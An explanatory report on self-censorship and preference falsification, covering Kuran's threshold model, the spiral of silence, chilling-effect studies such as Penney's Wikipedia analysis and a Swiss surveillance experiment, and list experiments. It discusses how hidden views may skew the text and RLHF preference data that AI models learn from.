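# Self-censorship and the record of human values that AI learns from

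## What does it mean to hide a preference, and how do AI systems learn from what people express?

Chatbots and similar AI systems get much of their information about human values from the text people publish, the answers they rate, and the conversations they have with the systems. But people do not always say what they think. Economists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied the gap between held and stated views since at least the 1970s, mostly to explain elections and revolutions. If the gap is large and runs in a consistent direction, an AI that learns from public expression will learn a skewed version of what people want.

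### Silence and false statements

Suppose a town is debating whether to ban a drug-treatment clinic from its high street. A teacher thinks the ban is wrong. One of her neighbours says so in the town's online group, and within days strangers have posted his home address and a fabricated photograph of him buying heroin. To stay out of trouble, the teacher can write nothing, or she can write that she supports the ban, perhaps because a colleague has asked her directly and silence would look suspicious.

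Self-censorship is withholding a view one holds for fear of the consequences, as when an opponent of the ban writes nothing. Preference falsification is stating a preference other than one's private one because of social or political pressure, as when that opponent writes in favour of the ban. Self-censorship leaves a true view out of the record, while preference falsification also adds a false one, so it shifts the count further. Suppose ten residents are privately split five to five. If two opponents of the ban stay quiet, the online group has three messages against it and five in favour, so opponents make up 38% of the messages. If the same two write in support instead, there are three messages against and seven in favour, and the opponents' share falls to 30%.

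False statements are also harder to notice. Anyone who knows that ten people live on the street can see that two have not posted, but no headcount exposes the two who posted the opposite of what they think. (For text from the open internet even the headcount is impossible, since nobody has a list of the people who might have written.)

Fear is part of both definitions. Most people who never post about a clinic are not hiding a preference; they have no strong opinion or have better things to do. A voter who picks a second-choice candidate because the favourite cannot win is not falsifying a preference, since nobody sees the vote. When fear of surveillance, punishment or attack reduces lawful speech or activity, researchers call the drop a chilling effect. The teacher's silence would be a small part of such a drop, and the total size has to be measured.

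### Kuran's account of why people do it

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification". *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models a society in which people vote openly while pressure groups compete for their support. He defines a person's private preference as the one they would express in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they gain more than they lose by doing so, so a policy that few people favour in private can win strong public support.

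Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, sorts those benefits and costs into three kinds. Intrinsic utility is what a person gets from the outcome itself. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of speaking one's own mind. Reputational utility depends on how other people respond to what one says. Its negative side, the reputational cost, is what a person expects to lose socially, professionally or legally by stating a view. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives an example. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone would like the outcome to be 30 and would also like to say 30, but saying 70 would please others most. If she cares little for her reputation, she says 30. If she thinks she cannot affect the outcome and does not much mind misstating her view, she says 70. More likely she says a number in between, so a stated preference can differ from both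 what she wants and what others want to hear.

An earlier version is simpler and easier to calculate with. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, reasoned that a single voice in a large society hardly affects which policy wins. A person can therefore treat the outcome as given and weigh reputation against integrity alone:

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here x is the private preference and y the public one, both running from 0 (full support for the status quo) to 1 (full opposition). R is the reputational reward for being known to hold y, and it grows with the share of people who openly belong to the same camp. N is the value of honesty, which is greatest when y equals x and shrinks as the difference between them grows.

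Rasmusen was not fully persuaded by the ingredients. He objected that many people do not care about expressing themselves at all. In a small group, where a speech may decide the matter, people might exaggerate their position to pull the result their way, which distorts the record even when nobody is afraid. He also pointed out that people sometimes follow the crowd because they trust its judgement more than their own. This last objection matters for anyone inferring opinions from a record, because people who have deferred to the crowd in this way are not hiding a different view.

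Kuran uses "public opinion" to mean the distribution of public preferences across a society, and "private opinion" to mean the distribution of private preferences. People tend to conflate the two in ordinary speech. A newspaper poll might measure either, or something in between, depending on how much respondents trust its promise of anonymity.

### The spiral of silence

About a decade before Kuran, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed a similar idea. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, she started from a puzzle in the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties ran level in voting intentions while expectations about the winner swung sharply. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), she proposed that people constantly monitor which views are gaining ground because they fear isolation. Those who feel they are winning speak up, while those who feel they are losing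 go quiet, which makes their side look weaker and leads more of them to fall silent. She defined public opinion as the opinion that people can voice "in public without fear of sanctions".

In her best-known test, she asked West Germans in 1972 to imagine a long train journey on which the other passengers start discussing a controversial subject. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of those who welcomed it said they would like to join in, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger. The worried group was larger, with 388 respondents to 229, so a listener on that train would have misjudged the balance of opinion. The gap persisted when she split the sample by interest in politics. However, the test measured people's stated willingness to talk in an imagined situation and did not check what they actually do.

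Two of Noelle-Neumann's topics also did not fit the theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were clear minorities but were at least as willing to speak as the majority. She concluded that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who no longer care about isolation. A public record might then include the confident majority and the hard core but leave out the hesitant people in between.

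Kuran and Noelle-Neumann differ over what happens to the private views of people who keep quiet. In Kuran's 1989 model, a person's private preference stays fixed while the one they express in public changes. Noelle-Neumann counts doubt about one's own judgement as part of the fear of isolation, and in her account people on the losing side become unsure of themselves and may change their minds. In his book, Kuran comes somewhat closer to her view, arguing that a generation that grows up hearing only what its elders felt safe to say may never learn the objections they kept to themselves. How much private opinion can still be recovered probably depends on how long people have kept quiet.

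### Ten neighbours and one small change of mind

Kuran's formula can be applied to the clinic example with simple numbers. Let x measure how strongly each of ten residents privately opposes the ban. Suppose the reputational reward for a position equals the share of the street that openly holds it, and honesty carries the same weight as reputation. If a resident sees a share S opposing the ban, she gets (1 − S) + (1 − x) from backing it and S + x from opposing it. She openly opposes the ban once S reaches her threshold, 1 − x. The teacher, with x = 0.8, has a threshold of 0.2, so she will speak when two people out of ten already have.

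| Resident | Private opposition to the ban (x) | Opponents needed before speaking | Public position before | Public position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the attacked neighbour) | 1.0 | 0 | against | against |
| B (the teacher) | 0.8, then 0.9 | 2, then 1 | for | against |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | for | against |
| D | 0.7 | 3 | for | against |
| E | 0.6 | 4 | for | against |
| F | 0.5 | 5 | for | against |
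| G | 0.4 | 6 | for | against |
| H | 0.3 | 7 | for | against |
| I | 0.2 | 8 | for | against |
| J | 0.0 | 10 | for | for |

At first only A speaks against the ban. One dissenter is not enough to get anyone else to speak, so the other nine residents back the ban in public. Then the teacher meets a former patient, and her opposition rises from 0.8 to 0.9. One dissenter is now enough for her, so she speaks too. Two dissenters are enough for C, three are enough for D, and so on down the table until everyone but J openly opposes the ban. The street's average private opposition has risen only from 0.53 to 0.54, while its open opposition has risen from 10% to 90%.

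Neither public record was accurate. In private, five residents leaned against the ban, four leaned towards it and one was undecided. B, C, D and E pretended to support the ban before the reversal, and G, H and I pretended to oppose it afterwards. Some of the people who join a sudden outbreak of dissent are only following the new crowd, so the dissent can look more honest than it is.

Even if everybody, including the teacher, had kept their original views, a false rumour that two residents opposed the ban would have set off the same sequence, and the nine opponents would then have continued to oppose it publicly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people copy one another, calls this feature of Kuran's theory multiple equilibria, meaning that more than one state of public opinion can be stable and that a shift past a critical point tips society from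 one to another.

The example follows a pattern from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he imagined 100 people in a square whose thresholds, the number of others who must riot before they join, run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. One person breaks a window, the next joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the crowds are nearly identical. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and training an AI on public statements is an inference of that sort.

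In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the population wants complete change, but nobody says so because the consequences of speaking out alone are too severe even for them. In that model, growing discontent can make a reversal possible, but something else has to start it, such as news that reveals how many others are hiding what they want.

Kuran's historical evidence consists largely of surprises. In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability; the Shah left the country 16 months later. Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* applied the same reasoning to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, whose citizens had "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising. These surprises fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because a population that sincerely changed its mind within a few months would also have surprised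 the CIA. A later computer simulation, *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, reproduced rare but sweeping cascades from Kuran's assumptions, after some refinements that the modellers considered crucial. The threshold model is best treated as a demonstration of what can happen, and finding out whether it happens often would require data on people's actual private and public views.

### How AI takes in what people express

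A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, absorbs human values by three main routes.

The earliest stage is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next words in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives an example from this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to state governors, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers have not yet given the model explicit guidance about what is good or what people want, so it picks up values from patterns in the text, such as which opinions people voice and what they praise or condemn. Opinions that people withhold add nothing to these patterns, and a faked opinion adds as much as a sincere one.

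AI systems also learn from comparisons and ratings, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the chatbot to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, meaning records of which AI answers people chose or rated higher, and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot towards the high-scoring ones.

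A common form of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and calculates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters choose A three times out of four, training produces a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. If the same raters would have split evenly in private, and some chose A only because B looked risky to endorse, the true gap is zero. The formula has no term for fear of endorsing an answer, so the chatbot is trained on the full 1.1 gap as if A were the better answer.

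Finally, AI systems can learn from the feedback people give while using a product. People press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answers, and they like and upvote each other's posts on social platforms. Developers can treat these clicks as ratings and train on them. Clicks are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but they come only from people who bother to click. A like on a social platform often shows the user's name to friends and employers, whereas a thumbs-up in a chat window usually reaches only the company. If Kuran is right about reputation, people should be less honest in their public likes than in their chatbot ratings.

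Lambert's book also covers other ways modern models are trained, including feedback that AI systems generate, written specifications of how a model should behave, and problems whose answers a program can check. These make a model's behavior depend less on what the public says, but some dependence remains because people write the specifications and the AI that gives the feedback was itself trained on human text.

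Researchers use the term "value learning" for inferring what people want from their words, choices and ratings so that an AI can act on it. Words and choices are only indirect evidence of what people want. A resident who says "I support the ban" may mean it or may be afraid to say otherwise, and a system cannot tell which without some assumption about why people speak as they do.

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve people with different values, instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer to a chosen perspective, and models whose answers match the spread of views in a population. According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), part of the motive is that RLHF often pools people's preferences and so may encode a consensus.

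Hidden preferences complicate this programme more than its definitions suggest. A model that matches a population's views has to match either public or private opinion, and on the clinic street these were far apart. The match is usually measured with opinion surveys, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), but people answering a survey are still telling somebody their views and may hide some of them. Presenting the whole range of answers does not solve this problem. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes that aim as covering all socially acceptable viewpoints, and the views people hide are often the ones they think are unacceptable.

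The concern about AI and hidden preferences therefore rests on a chain of four claims, and the chain can break at any link:

1. Threats, harassment and the fear of them make people hide views they hold. If most silence comes from indifference, little is missing.
2. The hidden views distort the text, ratings and clicks that developers collect, and do so in a consistent direction, so that collecting more of the same data would not average the error away. People might hide a view from their neighbours and still give it honestly on an anonymous rating form.
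3. The distorted data distort the model, despite everything else that goes into its training.
4. A correction exists, either a way to work out private preferences from the data developers already have or a way to ask people that makes an honest answer safe.

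## How much do people hold back when they feel watched or judged?

In opinion polls, around half of respondents say they keep some of their views to themselves. When researchers instead measure how people react to learning that someone may be watching or judging them, they usually find a much smaller change, and sometimes none. This gap matters because the public record would need a very different correction if half the population hid their views out of fear than if fear shifted answers by a few per cent.

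### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The documents described existing surveillance that many people first heard of that month, so researchers could compare online behaviour before and after.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney did this with Wikipedia. In a 2016 study he counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views in all. He chose articles that matched the terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. "Dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" were on the list, but so were "Pakistan" and "Nigeria". He then fitted a straight line to the monthly totals on each side of June 2013:

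Y = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the leaks)

Y is the number of views in a month, β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the rate of growth before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden jump or fall that month, and β₃ is any later change in the rate of growth. If the news frightened readers, β₂ should be negative, and β₃ should be negative too if they stayed away more and more.

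Average monthly views fell by 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, and the estimated immediate drop was more than 30%. Part of that immediate drop came from the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the estimate was just under 25%. Readership of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves around 10 percentage points that fear could explain.

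The excess drop ranges from 7 to 24 percentage points when other articles stand in for normal readership. Views of 30 of the more sensitive articles dropped by 26%. Views of articles on domestic security agencies dropped by 19% in one version of the analysis, though that fall could have been chance, and views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines, dropped by only 2%.

In *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a reviewer for The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care with the statistics but pointed out that he had only desktop page views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the slow decline after June 2013, but it is less likely to explain a sharp fall within one month.

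The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, submitted an analysis by Penney as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Department of Justice paid a statistician to review it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that Penney had assumed a break in June 2013 when he should have estimated the date from the data. Views of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Without the Hamas article, total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, which sent readers to articles such as "Jihad" and "ammonium nitrate". When Salzberg moved the break one month earlier, the model's results supported that date too. A rise in views after the bombing, followed by a return to normal, would look much like a chilling effect in June.

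Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that Salzberg had illustrated his case with the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which few people would be afraid to read. In a survey of 415 internet users, those four had some of the lowest scores for sensitivity. The four highest-scoring articles were on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, and their views rose until June 2013 and then fell abruptly. This helps Penney's case, because a chilling effect should reduce views of the most sensitive articles most. However, a bombing would also make articles about bombs popular. Penney replaced the largest spike, 138,363 views of "ammonium nitrate" in April, with the average of March and May and still found a drop, but that adjusts only one article.

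Some of Salzberg's objections are weaker. He complained that half of the months fell outside the model's 95% confidence band, but that band shows the uncertainty in the trend line, and individual months can fall outside it far more than 5% of the time. He also found that views in 2015–2018 were often back at their earlier peak. But his figures for those years cover all devices, while Penney's cover only desktops, so growth in phone reading could hide a lasting decline.

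The lawsuit did not resolve any of this, because the trial court dismissed it over standing and state secrets (Diaz, *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service*, 2021). Penney still reports both short-term and long-term drops, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026). A fall of about a tenth beyond the general decline seems plausible, but the page views alone cannot establish it because there was a bombing two months before the leaks.

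Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017). Across 41 countries, searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leaks. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so nobody can convert that into a number of missing searches. Some of the searches may also have moved elsewhere. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a clear rise in traffic to the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo from June 2013. Sören Preibusch, who studied Microsoft's search engine Bing and the anonymous browser Tor, concluded in 2015 that people had changed their habits but that the change soon faded.

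All these figures concern reading and searching. AI developers collect what people write, so a person who avoids reading the article on dirty bombs removes nothing from that text. *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2020) studied writing, following 9,818 Twitter accounts and 5.17 million tweets. In its preliminary results, people tweeted less after receiving automated legal threats over copyright. A legal threat is far more personal than news about the NSA, however. The study also compared tweeting before and after the threats, and people probably attract more threats while they are posting heavily, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

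### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues randomly assigned who would read about surveillance and when, to avoid the problem of coinciding events. They studied "dataveillance", in which companies and governments automatically and continuously collect and analyse the traces people leave online. In September and October 2023 they sent 19 prompts over six weeks to a sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, representative by age, gender and education. They analysed the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts.

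Each prompt consisted of a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance; otherwise they got a control version that did not. In one pair, the control article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the other described women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear of how the data might be used under the ban. Participants thought the study was about online news. Almost everyone saw both kinds of article at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across days.

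After reading, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the subject online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. For some subjects they were asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, and could say that they did not feel comfortable answering online.

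Reading about dataveillance lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). It also lowered the odds of being willing to search by 13% (odds ratio 0.87) and the odds of disclosing personal information by 23% (odds ratio 0.77). A 50% chance of being willing to search would therefore fall to 46.5%, and a 50% chance of disclosing would fall to 43.5%.

These effects are small, as the researchers say. Women reported 0.36 points less comfort with sharing opinions than men did, regardless of which articles they read. That gap is twice the effect of the surveillance articles, so existing differences in comfort may shape public discussion more than any single reminder of surveillance does. The researchers estimated that effects on individuals plausibly ranged from −0.50 to +0.17, so reading about surveillance seems to have made a few participants more willing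 to share, perhaps out of defiance.

The experiment's main limitation is that it mostly measured how comfortable people said they were, and nobody in it posted an opinion anywhere. Pasting a link and answering a personal question are closer to real behaviour, but the audience was a university research team. The researchers later invited 33 participants to focus groups, where some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. This suggests the experiment understates how much people hold back, although this evidence is also self-reported.

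It is also unclear whether feeling watched caused the change. At each prompt, the researchers asked participants to rate statements such as "My every move is watched online". The surveillance articles raised these ratings by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. If feeling watched explained the whole effect, that small increase would have to have caused a fall in comfort about four times as large. The scale may have been too crude to measure what people felt. Alternatively, the articles' content may explain part of the effect, since giving an opinion on period-tracking data is different from giving one on abortion bans. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 subjects, online grooming and household electricity use, because the surveillance versions had not made readers feel more watched.

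It is unclear whether the effect accumulates. By chance, some participants received more surveillance articles than others, but the researchers found no robust link between the number received and average comfort with sharing opinions. Going from no surveillance articles to only surveillance articles was associated with an estimated change in comfort of −0.42, with a standard error of 0.26. This null result is weak evidence because surveillance articles made up close to 70% of what most people received, so there was little variation to analyze. If each article lowered comfort by 0.17 for that day only, the expected change would be −0.17, and if the effects built up, the drop would be larger. The margin of error, from about −0.93 to +0.09, includes both possibilities as well as zero.

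Greater total exposure was associated with less comfort in searching, but not with less disclosure. Over the six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last, possibly because participants got used to the questions.

### Putting a name to an opinion

In Kuran's theory, the pressure comes more from other people than from data collection. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) tested this pressure on 3,152 Americans in 2021 and 2023. Participants said how far they agreed that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports, and that many people are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked for permission to post each answer on Twitter under the participant's own name. They expected the recruitment platform to withhold participants' names, but told them this only at the end. Only 13% of participants thought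 publication extremely unlikely, so most seem to have taken the request seriously.

Only 24% agreed to publish, though about 40% of people with strongly liberal views did. Conservative views were more common in the sample, but going from the most liberal answer to the most conservative one lowered the chance of agreeing by 17 percentage points. The difference was 22 points among Democrats, 17 among independents, and 7 among Republicans, though the Republican difference could have been chance. The norm on these two subjects in those years favored liberal views.

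Fear accounts for only part of this pattern. Participants' reported fear of backlash explained 24% of the variation in willingness to publish across the left–right scale among Democrats, 34% among independents and none among Republicans. Moderates were the least willing to publish, but they were also more likely to say that the issues did not interest them much, so many of them were not self-censoring as this report defines it.

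The study's experiments are better evidence of what pressure does. In 2021, some participants learned that their answers might become public while they could still change them, which tests for preference falsification. Stated views moved left by 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the original seven-point scale. The shift is statistically significant only after adjusting for characteristics such as age and political leaning. Without that adjustment, it is 0.041.

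Most of the movement came from the second statement participants answered, where the adjusted shift was 0.073. The shift on the first was 0.030, which could have been chance. The difference makes sense, because participants heard about publication only after answering the first statement. They could go back and revise that answer, but only six did. The estimate is rough, because the group that knew about publication and had read nothing about backlash had 136 people.

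Other participants read a warning about "cancel culture" and people who had lost their jobs over social media posts. Their willingness to publish was 1.5 to 2.2 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Morales and Samahita suggest that most people had already heard plenty about the subject. The leftward shift disappeared among people who knew about publication and had also read the warning. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and their explanation, that the text made people more protective of free speech, is a guess made after the fact.

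Learning that others speak up had a clearer effect. In 2023, some participants read that 60% or 67% of an earlier group had been willing to publish, depending on the statement, while others read that 13% or 7% had. The figures were real and came from different US states. The high figures raised willingness by 5.4 points compared with the low ones, or 4.3 after adjustment. In a follow-up, willingness was 4.5 points higher among people given the high figures than among those given no figure, but that difference was not statistically significant. Among people who had read the backlash warning, the effect was close to zero.

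This gives a rough check on the threshold model, in which a little dissent can spread widely, but only if each new speaker brings in about one more. Here, when the share of others said to speak up was roughly 50 points higher, willingness rose by 5 points, or one extra speaker for every ten. At that rate, a small amount of dissent would fade quickly. This is weak evidence against cascades in general, though, because participants did not know which views the others had wanted to publish, and the effect might be larger among friends or neighbours than among anonymous strangers.

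Morales and Samahita say their results come from a time when liberal norms were especially prominent in social and mainstream media, and they expect pressure to conform to outlast those norms. The size of the effects may therefore carry over to other periods better than their direction. Anyone using data from 2021 and 2023 to correct today's public record for hidden conservative views would first have to show that the prevailing norms are still liberal.

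In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), the economist Luca Braghieri compared what college students said about sensitive political subjects in private and in public. He found that the answers differed and that the public ones were less informative about what students thought. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski pooled studies of Noelle-Neumann's theory in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018). People who believed that others shared their opinion were more willing to express it, but the average relationship was small. Many of these studies, like Noelle-Neumann's train test, rely on what people say they would do.

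### Laws that did not bring the expected silence

Two studies in the review by Festic and colleagues looked for a chilling effect on speech after a new law and did not find a clear one. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) aimed to reduce hate speech on social media, and critics feared that it would deter lawful comments too. Maaß, Wortelker and Rott (2024) examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. This is the largest study of actual speech in this group, so it deserves weight. However, the number of comments might stay the same if some cautious people left and bolder ones took their place.

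Hong Kong's national security law is a much harder test, because it directly threatens people for political speech. Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024) surveyed 504 residents in two waves and found no direct chilling effect on expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and those who did so were more politically engaged. The result is hard to interpret because people who fear a security law have good reason to be careful when answering a survey about it, and the most frightened may not have taken part. Even at face value, the result is only partly reassuring for anyone who learns from public text, because if people keep talking but restrict who can see their posts, less of the conversation is public.

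### Why polls give larger numbers than experiments

| Design | Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after an event | Penney's Wikipedia study | Views of sensitive articles | Down 19% to over 30%; about 10 points beyond the general decline |
| Before and after an event | Marthews and Tucker | Google searches for sensitive terms | Down about 5% |
| Before and after a law | Maaß, Wortelker and Rott | Number and tone of Facebook comments | No sign of self-censorship |
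| Two-wave survey around a law | Mak, Koo and Rojas | Political expression on Facebook | No direct effect |
| Randomised articles about surveillance | Festic and colleagues | Comfort with sharing opinions, 1 to 5 | Down 0.17 |
| Randomised articles about surveillance | Festic and colleagues | Willingness to search and to disclose | Odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.77 |
| Randomised awareness of publication | Morales and Samahita | Stated views, 0 to 1 | 0.04 to 0.05 towards the norm |
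| Randomised warning about backlash | Morales and Samahita | Willingness to publish under one's name | Down about 2 points, not significant |
| Randomised news that many others speak | Morales and Samahita | Willingness to publish under one's name | Up 4 to 5 points |
| Self-report | Swiss, British and US surveys | Whether people say they hold back | 20–45%, 57% and 62% |

The self-reports in the last row come from several surveys. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45%, depending on the activity, said they held back because of dataveillance. Michael Latzer and Noemi Festic worked on both this survey and the later Swiss experiment, so different countries or rival schools of thought cannot explain the contrast between the two. Morales and Samahita cite a YouGov poll in which 57% of British respondents said they sometimes stop themselves from expressing political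 or social views for fear of how others will react, and a Cato Institute poll in which 62% of Americans agreed that the political climate kept them from saying things they believe.

Much of the difference arises because the polls and the experiments measure different things. Someone who held back an opinion once at a family dinner can truthfully tell YouGov that they sometimes stop themselves. An experiment measures how much one article or one sentence changes the average answer on one day, and a small average change can hide a strong reaction in a minority. If one in six participants in the Swiss experiment had become a full point less comfortable and the rest had not reacted, the average fall would still have been 0.17.

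Experiments also miss the fear that participants already have when they arrive. Swiss participants who had just read an article that didn't mention dataveillance still scored 3.69 out of 5 on the sense of being watched, so the researchers could measure only the effect of one more reminder. To measure the full effect of surveillance, they would need a comparison group that felt unobserved, and such people are hard to find among internet users. Participants also faced little risk. For ethical reasons, researchers will not expose them to real harassment, and almost nobody would have seen the Twitter page in the American study.

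Polls, on the other hand, probably overstate how much people leave out of the record because of fear. The Cato question suggests both the behaviour and an excuse for it, and some respondents may count ordinary tact as silence. People can also say they cannot speak freely to make a political point. In the study by Morales and Samahita, Republicans worried most about restrictions on free speech, but they were also the group in which holding a conservative view made the least difference to willingness to publish. Their worry may have had some basis, since fewer of them than Democrats agreed to publish (19% compared with 28% among those who saw no warning or other treatment), but it was a poor guide to which of them would stay silent.

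A poll can also underestimate self-censorship, because someone who is afraid to state an opinion in public may be just as reluctant to tell an interviewer that they are hiding one.

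## How far do private opinions differ from public ones?

Researchers can work around people's reluctance to admit what they hide by asking a question in a way that conceals each person's answer, even from the interviewer. Political scientists most often do this with the list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984. Researchers can compare its results with answers to a direct question to estimate how far stated opinions differ from private ones.

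### How a list experiment works

Suppose a polling firm wants to know how many people in the town with the drug-treatment clinic oppose the ban. It recruits 2,000 residents and splits them at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.40. The second group reads the same three statements plus a fourth, "The clinic should stay open", and its average is 1.75. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.35 comes from the fourth statement, and about 35% of residents want the clinic to stay. If only 25% say so when the firm asks them directly, the sensitivity bias is ten points. (Sensitivity bias is the difference between answers to a direct question and the truth, caused by the question being delicate.)

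A resident who answers "two" doesn't reveal which statements they accept, but one who answers "four" reveals that they accept all of them, including the sensitive one. Researchers therefore look for a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full. The method also assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others.

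Like the small average changes in the Swiss experiment, a small gap between private and public opinion can make it hard to see that a large share of a minority is hiding its view. Only 35% of the town's residents hold the view, so the 10-point gap means that 29% of those who hold it (10 out of 35) are hiding it. If 10% of residents held a view and half of them hid it, the gap would be only five points.

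The disadvantage of the list experiment is noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

√(0.9²/1,000 + 0.9²/1,000) ≈ 0.04

which gives a 95% margin of about eight points either way. The true share of residents who want the clinic to stay could be anything from 27% to 43%. A direct question to all 2,000 would have a margin of about two points. The list does worse because only half the sample sees the statement that matters, and differences in how many people own bicycles blur the result.

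Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated that a typical list experiment with 2,000 people has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to be equally precise. A slightly biased direct question can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased but noisy list experiment. With 1,000 people, according to the paper's *Errata*, the list experiment is the better choice only if the bias exceeds 5.6 points. For a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at all, the bias must be at least about 16 points.

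### What 264 list experiments found

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment run by the end of 2017, published or not. They found 487. In 264 of these, researchers had expected a particular kind of false answer and there was a direct question to compare with the list. In the table below, a positive number means more people claim something when asked directly than the list suggests, and a negative number means fewer people admit it.

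| Topic | Expected false answer | Average gap in points (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Claiming support | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Denying opposition | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Denying it | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting | Claiming to have voted | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Denying it | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
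| Religious prejudice | Denying it | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |
| Prejudice against gay and lesbian people | Denying it | −1 (−8 to 6) | 16 |
| Tolerance of gay and lesbian people | Claiming it | −2 (−19 to 14) | 5 |

The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. They suggest that either the list does not give people enough cover or people really hold the views they report. Opposite errors may also offset each other in the average. In a 1994 American survey, people seemed to under-report some racial attitudes on policy by about ten points and over-report others, such as attitudes to interracial dating, by about the same amount. Because the method is so noisy, the safest conclusion is that average gaps of 10 to 15 points are unlikely on most topics, though gaps of five points could easily have gone undetected.

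The paper proposes that private and public opinions on a topic differ only when four conditions all hold. The respondent has someone in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse or the police. The respondent also believes that this person could learn the answer, knows which answer this person would prefer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. A citizen of a dictatorship answering a question about the dictator can easily meet all four conditions.

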